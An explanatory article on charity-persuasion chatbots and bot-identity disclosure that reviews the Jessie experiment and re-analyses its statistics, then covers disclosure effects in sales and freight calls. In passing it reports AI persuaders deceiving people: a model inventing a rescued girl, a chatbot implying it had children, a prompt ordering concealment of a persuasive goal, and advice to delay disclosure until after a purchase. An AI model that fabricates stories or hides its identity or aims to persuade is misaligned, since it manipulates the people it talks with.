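# Bot identity disclosure and persuasion-for-good dialogue agents

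## What is a persuasion-for-good agent, and how does one work?

A persuasion-for-good agent is a chatbot that tries to talk people into something its designers consider socially beneficial. Charity appeals are the usual test case, though researchers have also built such agents to promote healthier habits and better recycling. The party trying to change the other's mind or behaviour is called the persuader, and the other is the persuadee. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists counselling, debating and product recommendation among the other uses of persuasive chatbots, so little in the technique is specific to good causes.

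Whether people should know that a machine is trying to persuade them became a legal question early on. A California law in force since July 2019 requires commercial chatbots to identify themselves, and Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets transparency duties, became applicable in August 2026. If people are harder to persuade when they know they are talking to a machine, the designer of a well-meant agent has to choose between disclosing this and persuading more effectively. An influential early test of whether disclosure has this effect grew out of one task involving one charity.

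### The charity task

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, designed the task and ran it without a chatbot. They recruited 1,285 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, and collected 1,017 typed conversations between pairs of them over two months. Each participant first filled in a survey that covered personality and values. The researchers then randomly assigned one person in each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay for the task to the international charity Save the Children. Persuaders received tips on persuasion with sample sentences. Persuadees knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least ten turns each, both privately typed in how much they would give, up to the whole payment.

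Agreeing to donate during the chat is evidently a poor measure of persuasion. In the subset of conversations that the team studied closely, 236 persuadees agreed while chatting, but at the private step 88 of them gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised.

Of the persuadees, 545 (54%) gave something, and the average gift was $0.35. Later papers use these results as the human benchmark for their chatbots. But no group was asked to donate without persuasion, so nobody knows how many of the 54% would have given anyway.

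"Good" here means that the designers consider the goal good. Wang and colleagues wrote that designers must intend to benefit the persuadee before they begin any engineering, yet in their task the persuadee gives money to benefit children elsewhere. They defended the task as a relatively simple first case and suggested that other agents could help people pursue their own aims, such as exercising more.

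### Ten strategies

Four research assistants labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence to identify what the persuaders had done, and settled on ten strategies. Seven are persuasive appeals, which are messages meant to change the decision. The other three are persuasive inquiries, which are questions that build rapport or bring out something the persuader can use. The examples below are quoted from Wang and colleagues, with one spelling corrected.

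| Strategy | What the persuader does | Example | Labelled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record or an outside source to earn trust | "And the charity is highly rated with many positive rewards." | 779 |
| Donation information | Explains how to give, how much, and where the money goes | "Your donation will be directly deducted from your task payment." | 362 |
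| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence that a gift will do some good | "Your donation could possibly go to this problem and help many young children." | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Stirs empathy, anger or guilt, or draws the person in with a story | "Millions of children in Syria grow up facing the daily threat of violence." | 237 |
| Self-modelling | Announces an intention to give, as an example to follow | "I will match your donation." | 150 |
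| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request and follows it with a larger one | "Even five cents can help save children's life." | 134 |
| Personal story | Tells of someone's experience of giving or of receiving help | "My brother and I replaced birthday gifts with charity donations a few years ago." | 91 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for opinions or expectations about the donation | "What do you think of the charity?" | 180 |
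| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the organisation | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" | 167 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the persuadee's own life, where it bears on giving | "Do you have kids?" | 151 |

Another 1,737 sentences contained no strategy. These were greetings, thanks and requests for money. The team didn't count the requests as a strategy because every conversation includes one. The strategies also overlap. The line about five cents is both a small request and an argument about results, and an automatic classifier can easily mislabel it as a logical appeal.

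The scheme describes what persuaders do, but there is little evidence that any of its ten strategies works. When Wang and colleagues related the strategies to donations among 252 persuadees, only donation information showed a statistically significant link, at the 5% threshold. They suggested this might be because people who have already decided to give tend to ask how to donate. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), which used language models to relabel all 10,600 persuader turns under 41 strategies, notes that the original analysis did not correct for testing ten strategies together. This omission is serious because the chance of at least one test crossing the threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even if no strategy had any effect and the tests were independent.

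### The 2020 chatbot, step by step

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, used a chatbot named Jessie as the persuader. Jessie talked with 790 Mechanical Turk workers, who each earned $2 and could give away any part of it. Each message passed through the chatbot's three modules in order.

The language-understanding module reduced each user message to one of 14 labels, called dialogue acts, such as *agree-donation* or *ask-org-info* (a question about the charity). A neural network trained on the human conversations chose the label based on the message's words, a score for their emotional tone, the persuader's preceding message and some features of the spelling. It chose correctly 62% of the time, and adding hand-written rules and text patterns raised that to 84.1%. At that rate, if errors were independent, fewer than one in five conversations with ten user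 messages would have every message labelled correctly.

The dialogue manager received the label and picked the next move from a fixed agenda, which began with a greeting and then any inquiries. The appeals followed in a set order: credibility, emotion, logic, self-modelling, foot-in-the-door and personal story. Donation information always came with the first request for money. If the user asked a factual question, the manager switched to a side branch to answer it, then resumed where it had stopped. If the user agreed to donate, the chatbot began a closing routine, asking for the amount, then for a bigger one, then for confirmation. If the user never agreed, the chatbot ended the conversation after its last appeal.

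The last module turned the chosen move into words. Inquiries came from templates, so every user in a given condition saw the same wording. For appeals, the module searched the sentences human persuaders had typed in the 2019 study. It compared the user's latest message with the messages that had preceded each stored sentence, giving rare words more weight than common ones. It then picked one of the three closest matches at random.

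An exchange printed by Shi and colleagues shows each step. Jessie asked whether the user knew of Save the Children. The user replied that they had heard a bit, would love to know more, and wondered whether Jessie knew much about the organisation. The first module labelled this reply *ask-org-info*, a request for information about the charity. Based on that label, the dialogue manager took the side branch and selected the matching move, which was to supply the information. It then returned to the agenda and selected one more standard question. The last module worded both moves and joined them. The user received a stock sentence describing the charity as an international non-governmental organisation that promotes children's rights, followed by "Have you donated to a charity before?", with no acknowledgement of their evident interest.

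Later in the same conversation, the user mentioned being a parent of two who hated to think of any child suffering. The agent replied with a request for a donation and a remark about the refugee crisis and "raising my kids in Syria". The search had found a remark that suited the topic, presumably typed by a human persuader the year before, but it implied that the program had children. The user offered $1, the agent followed its closing routine and asked for more, and the user raised the offer to $2.

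When the first module mislabelled a message, the agent continued with its agenda anyway. One participant complained of a partner who "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly", and Shi and colleagues suspect classification errors were the cause. They accepted this rigidity in exchange for experimental control. Because the order of appeals was fixed and the questions were identical, a difference between groups of users could come only from what the researchers had deliberately varied, or from chance.

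### From script to generated text

Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, allowed persuasion agents to generate replies instead of following a script. *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) describes an early agent of this kind, trained on the same 1,017 conversations. Fourteen evaluators talked repeatedly with this agent and with an older system that also generated its replies. They donated an average of $0.81 with the new agent and $0.54 with the older one, but with so few people, the difference is only suggestive.

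A model that generated its replies freely could repeat itself, or thank a user for a donation the user had just refused. In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) therefore had the model propose several replies at each turn and chose among them. A filter removed any candidate that shared at least half of its distinct words, counted across both sentences together, with an earlier sentence. They detected contradictions using a small profile of the user and the system, which recorded, for example, whether the user wanted to donate. A classifier then picked from the remaining candidates by imitating the choices one human expert had made over ten conversations, which took about three hours.

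Users could still feel ignored when a language model generated the persuader's replies. In *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2022), one person asked a plain language model who had founded the charity and was told only that it was an international organisation. To address this, the team split each reply into two parts. The first responded to the user with a retrieved fact or some social talk. The second continued the persuasion, still following a fixed order of strategies, with a language model writing the sentences.

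Getting the model to use the strategy it was supposed to use took some doing. In ordinary training a model adjusts itself to make the human-written reply *x* more probable. Here it learned the probability of *x* given a strategy *c* as well as the conversation so far, and the team added a penalty:

loss = −log P(*x* | conversation, *c*) + α · [label of the model's own reply ≠ *c*]

The bracket equals 1 when a separate classifier detects a strategy other than the intended one and 0 when the two match, and α sets the size of the penalty. The output matched the intended strategy about 62% of the time with this penalty, compared with at most 30% without it.

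A year later, most of these components were no longer needed. In *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) replaced the specially trained text generator with a version of GPT-3, a large general model from OpenAI, and told it in plain English what to do next, for example "The Persuader uses a logical appeal." The chatbot still used its strategies in a fixed order. Crowdworkers rated the prompted chatbot more convincing than the trained one (4.29 versus 3.77 on a five-point scale).

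PersuaBot, described in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024), also dropped the fixed order. It was given no list of strategies and no persuasion dialogues to train on. A language model drafts a reply, and further calls to the model identify the strategy behind each part and check its factual claims against the charity's website. If a claim fails the check, the system looks for a true one that serves the same purpose. In one draft, the model invented a girl called Maria whom the charity had rescued from poverty; the final reply instead described two sisters from the charity's website. The researchers counted 72 different strategies in the simulated charity conversations. With new task instructions and a different official website for facts, the same system also recommended holidays in Japan and gave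 advice on respiratory viruses.

*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave two current models a prompt that listed the original study's ten strategies, with a line of explanation for each. The prompt instructed the models to get their partner to donate as much as possible, without inventing facts or stories. The donors were simulated, so the success rates, which were above 85% in every condition, are weak evidence about human generosity. The study is more useful for showing that instructions can set a model's role, since the same two models, given other instructions, haggled over second-hand goods as buyers and comforted people in distress.

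*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested persuasion on human donors. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model made by Anthropic, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm tried to persuade participants to donate a £1 bonus they could otherwise keep. The model was instructed to base its arguments on the impact a donation would have. It raised 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did.

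Jessie could pursue only one goal because its builders had written that goal into every module. The newer systems are general-purpose agents. The deployer, who puts the model to use and writes its instructions, sets the goal in a sentence and can change it by rewriting that sentence.

### Kinds of disclosure

People who call for "disclosure" can mean several things. Identity disclosure tells people that they are talking to a machine. In the 2020 experiment, half of the participants saw the name tag "Jessie" beside every message, and the other half saw "Jessie (bot)".

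The tag did not reveal the purpose of the conversation. Intent disclosure tells people that the system is trying to persuade them, and of what. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compares the two kinds of disclosure in an experiment on political issues in Britain. One group saw an AI label modelled on the European Union's design. Another saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions quoted on it, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to conceal its persuasive goal.

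Under disclosure on request, a system says it is an AI only if a person asks. This protects only people who are suspicious enough to ask, and only if the system is set up to answer honestly. The 2020 chatbot, Jessie, had a side branch for questions about the charity, how to donate and whether Jessie would donate too. Shi and colleagues mention no branch for users who asked whether Jessie was human.

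The timing of disclosure also varies. *Refine and Imitate* clearly told users that they had been talking to a chatbot and that the research was about persuasion, but only at the end of each conversation, after the chatbot had finished trying to persuade them.

A persuader's displayed identity is the label on the screen, and its perceived identity is what the persuadee believes it to be. The two can differ even when the label is in plain view. In the Jessie experiment, they were almost unrelated. Among people who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36.1% said afterwards that they had been talking to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only "Jessie". Some people trusted the warmth of the replies over the bot label, while others who saw no such label inferred from the speed of the answers that they were talking to a machine.

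Researchers can assign labels at random, so a difference between the label groups reflects the label. They cannot assign beliefs, so a link between belief and donation doesn't show that the belief affected the donation. For example, enjoying the conversation may make someone more likely both to think Jessie is a person and to donate, even if the belief itself has no effect.

### Why a label might matter, or might not

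Three ideas from psychology lie behind the experiments, and they predict different things.

One view, known as "computers are social actors", holds that people apply social habits to machines without much thought. They treat machines politely, expect politeness back and judge them by the standards they use for people. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which Twitter users rated a bot-run account much as they rated a human-run one, and another in which people gained as much emotionally from confiding in a chatbot as in a person. On this view, the word "bot" should change little, and Shi and colleagues' first hypothesis was that both labels would do equally well.

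According to the "uncanny valley of mind", by contrast, a machine that seems almost human can cause unease, and so can a human who behaves like a machine. In one experiment, people felt uncomfortable with a human partner who, unknown to them, was speaking a chatbot's lines. A chatbot might therefore put people off by asking about their children, even if a person asking the same question would not. Because the idea can explain discomfort with both humanlike bots and robotic humans, it is hard to refute with a single result.

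People tend to resist when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them, whether it is a bot or a human salesperson. Psychologists call this reactance. If reactance is the main reason disclosure weakens persuasion, telling people that they are talking to a bot should weaken it only to the extent that they suspect a motive, and telling them that the bot intends to persuade them should weaken it more.

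These ideas make conflicting predictions about personal questions. Research on question-and-behaviour effects has found that asking people about an action, such as giving blood, can make them more likely to do it, and their answers also give the persuader information to use. If people treat computers as social actors, a chatbot should get the same benefit from asking, but unease or reactance could cancel it. Shi and colleagues therefore combined the two name tags with four openings: personal questions, non-personal questions, both kinds, or an immediate request for money. This made eight groups of roughly 100 people each.

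## Did labelling the charity chatbot as a bot reduce donations?

Shi and colleagues concluded that, among all participants, the bot label had no effect on whether people donated. They reported a drop only after discarding about half of the participants, those whose belief about whether the chatbot, Jessie, was a bot didn't match its name tag. Discarding them could have produced most of that drop even if the label had no effect.

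Each participant saw the name tag at least ten times. The researchers told participants that they would be talking about a charity and that any gift would come out of their $2 pay. After the chat, participants rated their partner in a survey and said whether it was a chatbot or a human. They then privately entered the amount they would actually give. The $2 limit left little room for gifts to vary, so the main outcome is whether participants gave anything.

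The 790 participants remained after the researchers removed careless or uncooperative people, such as anyone who typed fewer than 50 words in the whole conversation. The article doesn't report how many people were removed. If some people type less because they dislike talking to a bot, removing them would hide part of the label's effect. However, the eight groups had similar demographics, which is mildly reassuring.

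### The comparison across all participants

Overall, 45% of participants donated. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 54% donated to human persuaders, but participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, so the nine-point gap doesn't measure the effect of replacing a human persuader with a chatbot. People Jessie asked for money straight away donated more often than those it questioned first, though the difference was not statistically significant.

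In their article, Shi and colleagues plot the donation rates of all eight groups but give no coefficient or confidence interval comparing "Jessie (bot)" with "Jessie" among all 790 people. They refer readers to their supplement for details of the interactions, and conclude that perceived identity affected donations but displayed identity did not. They published their data, so anyone can calculate the missing estimate.

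The size of the experiment limits what we can conclude from a null result. With about 395 people under each label and 45% of them donating, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points either way. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop, but it could easily have missed a drop from 45% to 40%, which would mean losing one donor in nine.

### The label did not change what people believed

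Nearly two-thirds of the people who saw the name "Jessie" without a bot label worked out that they were talking to a bot. The share was slightly lower among people who saw the label, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

People relied on other clues. One participant decided that Jessie was human because "They reminded me to exit out of the chat." Another decided that Jessie was a bot because of Jessie's phrasing. Participants had to choose between human and bot in the survey, and at least one who chose "bot" described being divided.

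The experiment therefore compared two groups with almost the same beliefs about whether they were talking to a bot. It can show the effect of adding the word "bot" to a clumsy chatbot's name. It provides much less evidence about how people react when they learn that they are not talking to a person, as they had thought, because hardly anyone seems to have learned this from the label.

### Belief and giving

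Belief did go with giving. Shi and colleagues used logistic regression, which models the odds of a gift, meaning the chance *p* that someone gives divided by the chance that they don't:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* · *x*

Here *x* is 1 for people in one category and 0 for people in the other, so a coefficient *b* means that being in the first category multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*. The two main coefficients translate as follows.

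| Comparison | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | A 50% chance becomes | A 45% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought Jessie was human, against thought it was a bot (all participants) | 0.44 | 1.55 | 61% | 56% |
| Saw "Jessie (bot)", against saw "Jessie" (only people whose belief matched the tag) | −0.52 | 0.59 | 37% | 33% |

Overall, 45% of people donated. If the regression had no other variables, the first coefficient would mean that roughly 52% of people who thought Jessie was human donated, compared with 41% of the rest.

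That is a sizeable gap, but the researchers did not assign beliefs at random, and there is reason to think that refusing to donate led some people to believe Jessie was a bot. People who refused saw more of Jessie's script than people who agreed early, including the repeated requests that made one participant think it was a bot. In the reduced sample, people who thought they were talking to a bot also used more words such as "but" and "not", as people might when turning down a request.

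### Discarding the people who disbelieved the tag

Shi and colleagues thought this disbelief was obscuring the label's effect, so they reran the regression on only the participants who believed the displayed identity. This second regression produced the −0.52.

| Name tag | Thought Jessie was human | Thought Jessie was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| "Jessie" | 34.3%, kept | 65.7%, discarded |
| "Jessie (bot)" | 36.1%, discarded | 63.9%, kept |

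Of the roughly 390 people who remained, everyone in the unlabelled group thought Jessie was human and everyone in the labelled group thought it was a bot. No analysis of this sample can therefore separate the effect of the label from that of the belief.

People who would think Jessie was a bot under either label stay in the sample only if assigned "Jessie (bot)", and people who would think Jessie was human under either label stay only if assigned "Jessie". If the label changed nobody's mind, which is consistent with the belief figures, the two remaining groups contain entirely different kinds of people.

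In that case, a label with no effect should produce a coefficient of about −0.44 in the reduced sample, because among all participants the log-odds of donating were 0.44 lower for people who thought Jessie was a bot than for those who thought it was human. Shi and colleagues found −0.52. The standard error for a sample of this size is about 0.2, so the difference is well within sampling error.

Participants' ratings of the conversation are another reason to distrust the reduced sample. Among all participants, the label significantly affected only one of the seven ratings of Jessie and the chat. People who saw "Jessie (bot)" found the conversation slightly *more* natural, perhaps because they expected less of a bot. In the reduced sample, the label appeared to make all seven ratings worse, including naturalness. A label can't make the same conversations seem both more and less natural on average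 to comparable people. Only the full sample kept the groups that random assignment had created, though Shi and colleagues thought the reduced sample gave a clearer picture.

Discarding participants based on a question asked after the treatment is a common mistake. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found it in 59 articles and 36 dissertations. They show that it can bias a result even when the same proportion fails in each group, because different kinds of people may fail. In the Jessie experiment, the proportions differed widely, at 65.7% and 36.1%.

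They also give a formula for the range of answers that the data allow. The target is the average outcome among people who would pass the check under every treatment, which here means people who would believe whichever tag they saw. To find the range for one group, the analyst trims a share of its passers from the top or the bottom, equal to the failure rate in the other group divided by the pass rate in this one:

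- For "Jessie": 36.1 / 34.3 = 1.05
- For "Jessie (bot)": 65.7 / 63.9 = 1.03

Both shares exceed 1, so the analyst has to trim everyone. Among people who would have believed both tags, the donation rate could be anything from 0% to 100% under either tag, so the data put no limit on the label's effect on them. There may be no such people, because the two pass rates, 34.3% and 63.9%, add up to less than 100%.

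Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that scholars often distort their own results by conditioning on something the treatment could have affected. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), such a comparison generally has a causal meaning only if each person's value on the later variable would have been the same under either treatment. Whether a person's belief about Jessie matches the tag can't meet that condition if the belief is fixed, because changing the tag turns a match into a mismatch.

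In the experiment described in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022), people read a fictional news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then said which it had been about. Their answers reflected what they already thought of the economy, so dropping people who answered wrongly mixed prior beliefs with the effect of the story. Crowdworkers who expect to meet bots could distort the Jessie result in the same way.

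One standard way to improve the analysis is to use the random label as an instrument for belief, dividing the label's effect on donations by its effect on belief. Nakamura and Imai (2026) point out in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* that this assumes the treatment works only through what the check measures. The label also moved belief by 1.8 points in the wrong direction, so the calculation would multiply any chance difference in donations by more than 50. Nakamura and Imai's own method corrects for imperfect checks but needs at least three separate checks, and Shi and colleagues asked about Jessie's identity only once.

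### People who suspected an unlabelled bot

Shi and colleagues also defined "suspicion" as a mismatch between perceived and displayed identity, and found that it interacted significantly with the label (p < 0.01). This interaction restates, in different variables, the gap between participants who thought they were talking to a human and those who thought they were talking to a bot, so it is not new evidence.

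Suspicious people who saw "Jessie" thought it was a bot, while those who saw "Jessie (bot)" thought it was human. Suppose the log-odds of giving were higher among people who thought Jessie was human, by *g* in the first group and *h* in the second. The effect of suspicion is then −*g* in the first group and +*h* in the second. The interaction is the difference between these effects, *h* − (−*g*) = *g* + *h*, so it is the sum of the two groups' gaps in log-odds.

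Of the four groups, people who saw "Jessie" and thought it was human were the most likely to donate, and those who saw "Jessie" but suspected a bot were the least likely. Shi and colleagues interpreted the suspicious group's low donation rate as support for the uncanny valley of mind, since the chatbot seemed to these people to be a machine posing as a person.

Comparing people who held the same belief is fairer than comparing the two halves of the reduced sample, because the label hardly changed what people believed. Among people who thought Jessie was a bot, those who saw the label donated more often than those who didn't, while among people who thought it was human, those who saw the label donated less often. Most participants thought Jessie was a bot, so leaving out the label may have made the majority less likely to donate and the minority more likely, with little overall effect. The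 article reports no test of either difference, so this is only a hypothesis, but it matters for charities deciding whether to hide their bots.

### Personal questions

The personal questions provide the strongest evidence that identity matters more in some conversations than in others. Among all participants, Shi and colleagues found a significant interaction between personal questions and thinking that Jessie was human (coefficient 1.02). The odds ratio for personal questions against no questions was therefore about 2.8 times as large among people who thought Jessie was human as among those who thought it was a bot.

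Different patterns could produce the same coefficient. The questions might make no difference to people who thought Jessie was a bot but raise a 50% chance of giving to about 73% among those who thought Jessie was human, which would mean that questions work when a human seems to be asking. Or they might make no difference to people who thought Jessie was human but lower a 50% chance to about 27% among those who thought Jessie was a bot, which would mean that people resent questions from a bot.

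This result is somewhat more credible than the others because the researchers controlled which questions participants were asked, but not what they believed about Jessie. The questions could still have affected those beliefs. One participant thought Jessie was human because it had asked whether they were a parent and seemed interested in their life. Someone who found the same question intrusive might have concluded that Jessie was a machine. The people who believed Jessie was human would then tend to be those who had liked the question, which could explain why they gave more.

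In the reduced sample, Shi and colleagues found that among people who got only personal questions, those who saw "Jessie (bot)" gave significantly less often than those who saw "Jessie". They concluded that people who recognise a bot don't like it to ask about their lives. However, the interaction between label and questions, which tests whether the label mattered more in some conditions than in others, was not significant. The original groups had about 100 people each, so the personal-questions comparison probably involved fewer than 40 people on one side and fewer than 70 on the other.

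### Broken promises

As in the earlier study with human persuaders, some people promised money in the chat and then gave a different amount in private. In the reduced sample, people who thought they were talking to a human had twice the odds of doing this (coefficient 0.70). Shi and colleagues suggest that people feel pressure to look generous in front of another person but not a bot.

The explanation is plausible, but the measure covers more than broken promises. It counts any mismatch between the amount promised and the amount given, so someone who promised $1 and gave $2 would count as inconsistent. Someone who refused in the chat and then gave nothing would presumably count as consistent. If people who thought Jessie was human made more promises, they also had more opportunities to break one.

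Personal questions seemed to reduce the problem. Among people who thought "Jessie" was human, those who were asked about themselves behaved more consistently than those who were asked nothing (interaction coefficient −1.52). Shi and colleagues suggest that such questions bring the two parties closer, which makes a promise harder to break. Charities that judge by pledges made in a chat may overestimate the advantage of seeming human.

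### Is resistance to a known bot protective?

Shi and colleagues argue that a fall in donations has a benefit, even though the charity loses money. If people who recognise a bot become warier of personal questions, they say, that wariness protects them when somebody uses a similar bot for harmful purposes. They therefore consider disclosure necessary, and find it concerning that some people took a labelled bot for a human.

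Their results give this argument only modest support. The label can't have protected the 36.1% who disbelieved or overlooked it, and the results across all participants don't clearly show that it made anyone more resistant. If disclosure doesn't reduce donations, that would reassure honest fundraisers, but it would also suggest that the label does little to protect people from dishonest ones.

The argument is stronger if it is based on recognition instead of the label. People who recognised Jessie as a bot donated less often, whether or not it was labelled, and if recognition was part of the reason, it gives people some protection. Most people would have this protection against a clumsy bot even without a label, because they would recognise it themselves. As bots become harder to recognise, more people would need a label that they notice and believe.

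This is hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' advice that designers make the chatbot more human-like, partly so that more users will think it is human and donate. Following that advice would weaken the resistance that they call protective. For bots that users recognise as bots, they offer competence as an alternative. Among people who thought Jessie was a bot, each one-level increase in how competent they rated it, on a five-level scale, was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of donating. Again, people gave these ratings after the conversation, so those Jessie had persuaded may have rated it more generously.

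Later evidence suggests that a chatbot can seem more human without being more persuasive. In one of the experiments on British political issues in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the researchers made some AI persuaders write messages of human length at human speed. Participants rated these persuaders 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but the persuaders changed attitudes by 4.2 points less, probably because they made far fewer factual claims. The researchers neither told participants whether their partner was an AI nor asked them, so the study does not show what effect a label would have had.

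Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Jessie's quality and the short conversations limited their study, and that results from one donation task may not carry over to other kinds of persuasion. Current models have largely removed the limitation of chatbot quality.

The weak label is harder to fix by improving the chatbot. Shi and colleagues call their one-word cue conservative and predict that a stronger one would produce larger effects. One way to strengthen the cue is to give participants reason to believe it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers told all 572 participants in a charity experiment that the study involved no deception and that their partner would be the human or language model they had been promised. The paper reports that neither kind of adviser changed what participants did with real money at stake. However, those participants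 were discussing with an adviser how to split a possible £97 prize, not facing a persuader who wanted their pay.

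## How much has disclosure cost in sales calls, services and other charity appeals?

The largest drop in sales on record from disclosure occurred in phone calls. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The chatbot sold as much as the company's proficient workers when it never mentioned being a machine, but purchases fell by more than 79.7% when it disclosed this before the conversation.

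### The loan calls

*Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, Leeuwis's summary of the experiment for marketers, describes the company as an online lender in Asia. The customers had good credit and had paid 11 of their 12 monthly instalments. The caller proposed renewing the loan, with a special offer that expired in 24 hours. The chatbot's voice was trained on the company's call-centre recordings, and 97% of customers didn't realise they were talking to a machine.

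That last figure means that almost none of the loan customers would have worked out that they were talking to a bot without being told. In the experiment with Jessie, the charity chatbot, most people recognised the bot with or without a label.

The 79.7% is a relative drop. If 20 in 100 customers had renewed with the undisclosed chatbot, about 4 in 100 would have renewed after early disclosure, a fall of 16 percentage points. If only 5 in 100 had renewed with the undisclosed chatbot, the same relative drop would be 4 points. The table scales the six groups' purchase rates so that the undisclosed chatbot's rate is 100.

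| Caller | Purchases |
|---|---|
| Chatbot, no disclosure | 100 |
| Proficient workers (top fifth on past performance) | About 100 |
| Chatbot, disclosure after the customer's decision | Slightly below 100 |
| Chatbot, disclosure at the end of the conversation | Lower than after the decision |
| Inexperienced workers (bottom fifth on past performance) | 20 to 25 |
| Chatbot, disclosure before the conversation | About 20 |

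The figure for inexperienced workers is a range because the published claim that the undisclosed chatbot was "four times more effective" than they were can be read in two ways. On either reading, a one-sentence disclosure lowered the chatbot from the level of the company's best callers to about the level of its worst.

According to Leeuwis, more than 56% of customers hung up after early disclosure, and the purchase rates count those calls as failures. If everyone who hung up would otherwise have stayed and bought as often as anyone else, hang-ups alone would have lowered purchases from 100, the level for the undisclosed chatbot, to 44. The observed level was about 20, so the customers who stayed on the line bought a little under half as often as customers of the undisclosed chatbot. Those who stayed were presumably more patient or more interested, which makes the remaining gap harder to dismiss.

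Luo and colleagues also found that disclosure made calls substantially shorter. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and considered it less knowledgeable and empathetic, although the calls were highly structured and the chatbot was equally competent with or without disclosure. The negative effect was smaller among customers who had experience with AI.

### Early or late disclosure

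Luo and colleagues present late disclosure as a way to reduce the damage to sales. This works in the sense that a disclosure made after the customer has decided can't affect the decision. Until then, the customer is in the same position as someone who is never told. Leeuwis advises businesses to wait until that point, which would preserve sales by making the disclosure useless to the customer in deciding whether to buy. The customer could still cancel later, but the purchase rate wouldn't include cancellations.

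Waiting until the end of the conversation to disclose that the caller was a chatbot did not fully prevent lost sales, even though customers had already heard the whole pitch from what seemed to be a human.

*The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which people chatted with working text-based sales chatbots. In the first, disclosure lowered trust in the firm, and lower trust was associated with a weaker intention to buy. This happened even when participants already knew they were dealing with a chatbot. In the second study, the loss of trust disappeared when the chatbot had a more sociable style.

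De Cicco and colleagues' third study varied when the chatbot disclosed its identity. Disclosure during the conversation reduced trust among people who scored high on speciesism, defined here as the belief that humans are superior to other species and entities, but disclosure before the conversation did not. Early disclosure was therefore safer for these chatbots, although it reduced sales the most for a loan company making unsolicited calls. The studies are hard to compare because De Cicco and colleagues measured trust and purchase intentions instead of purchases. Their participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas someone who receives an unwanted sales call can treat the word "chatbot" as a reason to hang up.

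### Calls to truck drivers

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) tested disclosure in calls that truck drivers had a practical reason to take. YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads, uses a voice chatbot to phone drivers and ask whether they can carry a particular shipment. The researchers randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of the call.

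In the version with disclosure only, the chatbot greeted the driver and introduced itself as the company's "AI customer service". It then said "I am the dispatcher", as the other versions did, which made the disclosure slightly less clear. Three other versions did not disclose the chatbot and made it sound more human by adding interjections such as "well" and "super", fillers such as "so, um", or both. The last version combined disclosure with both interjections and fillers.

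The table gives estimates from Xu and colleagues' online appendix, adjusted for differences between drivers and loads. Changes are in percentage points relative to the plain call without disclosure.

| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers willing to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voice, no disclosure | About 85% | About 35% |
| Plain voice, disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
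| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

In the first effect, the response rate fell by 11 percentage points, from about 85% to 74%, which is a relative fall of 13%. The published summary describes this as a reduction of around 11%. The relative fall for the loan chatbot was six times as large, but it was in purchases rather than responses.

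The willingness column counts drivers who never responded as unwilling, so it includes any business lost because disclosure drove people off the phone. It shows no such loss, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 4.0. Disclosure reduced the number of conversations but, as far as one can tell from the experiment, lost the platform few or no willing drivers. Perhaps most of those who dropped out would have declined the load anyway. Unlike in the loan calls, disclosure had no clear effect on the length of conversations.

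Drivers who said they were willing to make a delivery did not necessarily go on to complete one. Saying yes committed them to little, because the chatbot told those who asked about pay that somebody would discuss the price later. Disclosure made no measurable difference to the number of drivers whom the platform classed as highly interested, and only the version with fillers alone clearly increased that number.

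### Does a more human voice cancel the cost?

Xu and colleagues suggest that human-sounding speech may counteract the harm from disclosure. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's university, describes the benefits of such speech as similar with or without disclosure. This is right for willingness to take a load but wrong for responses.

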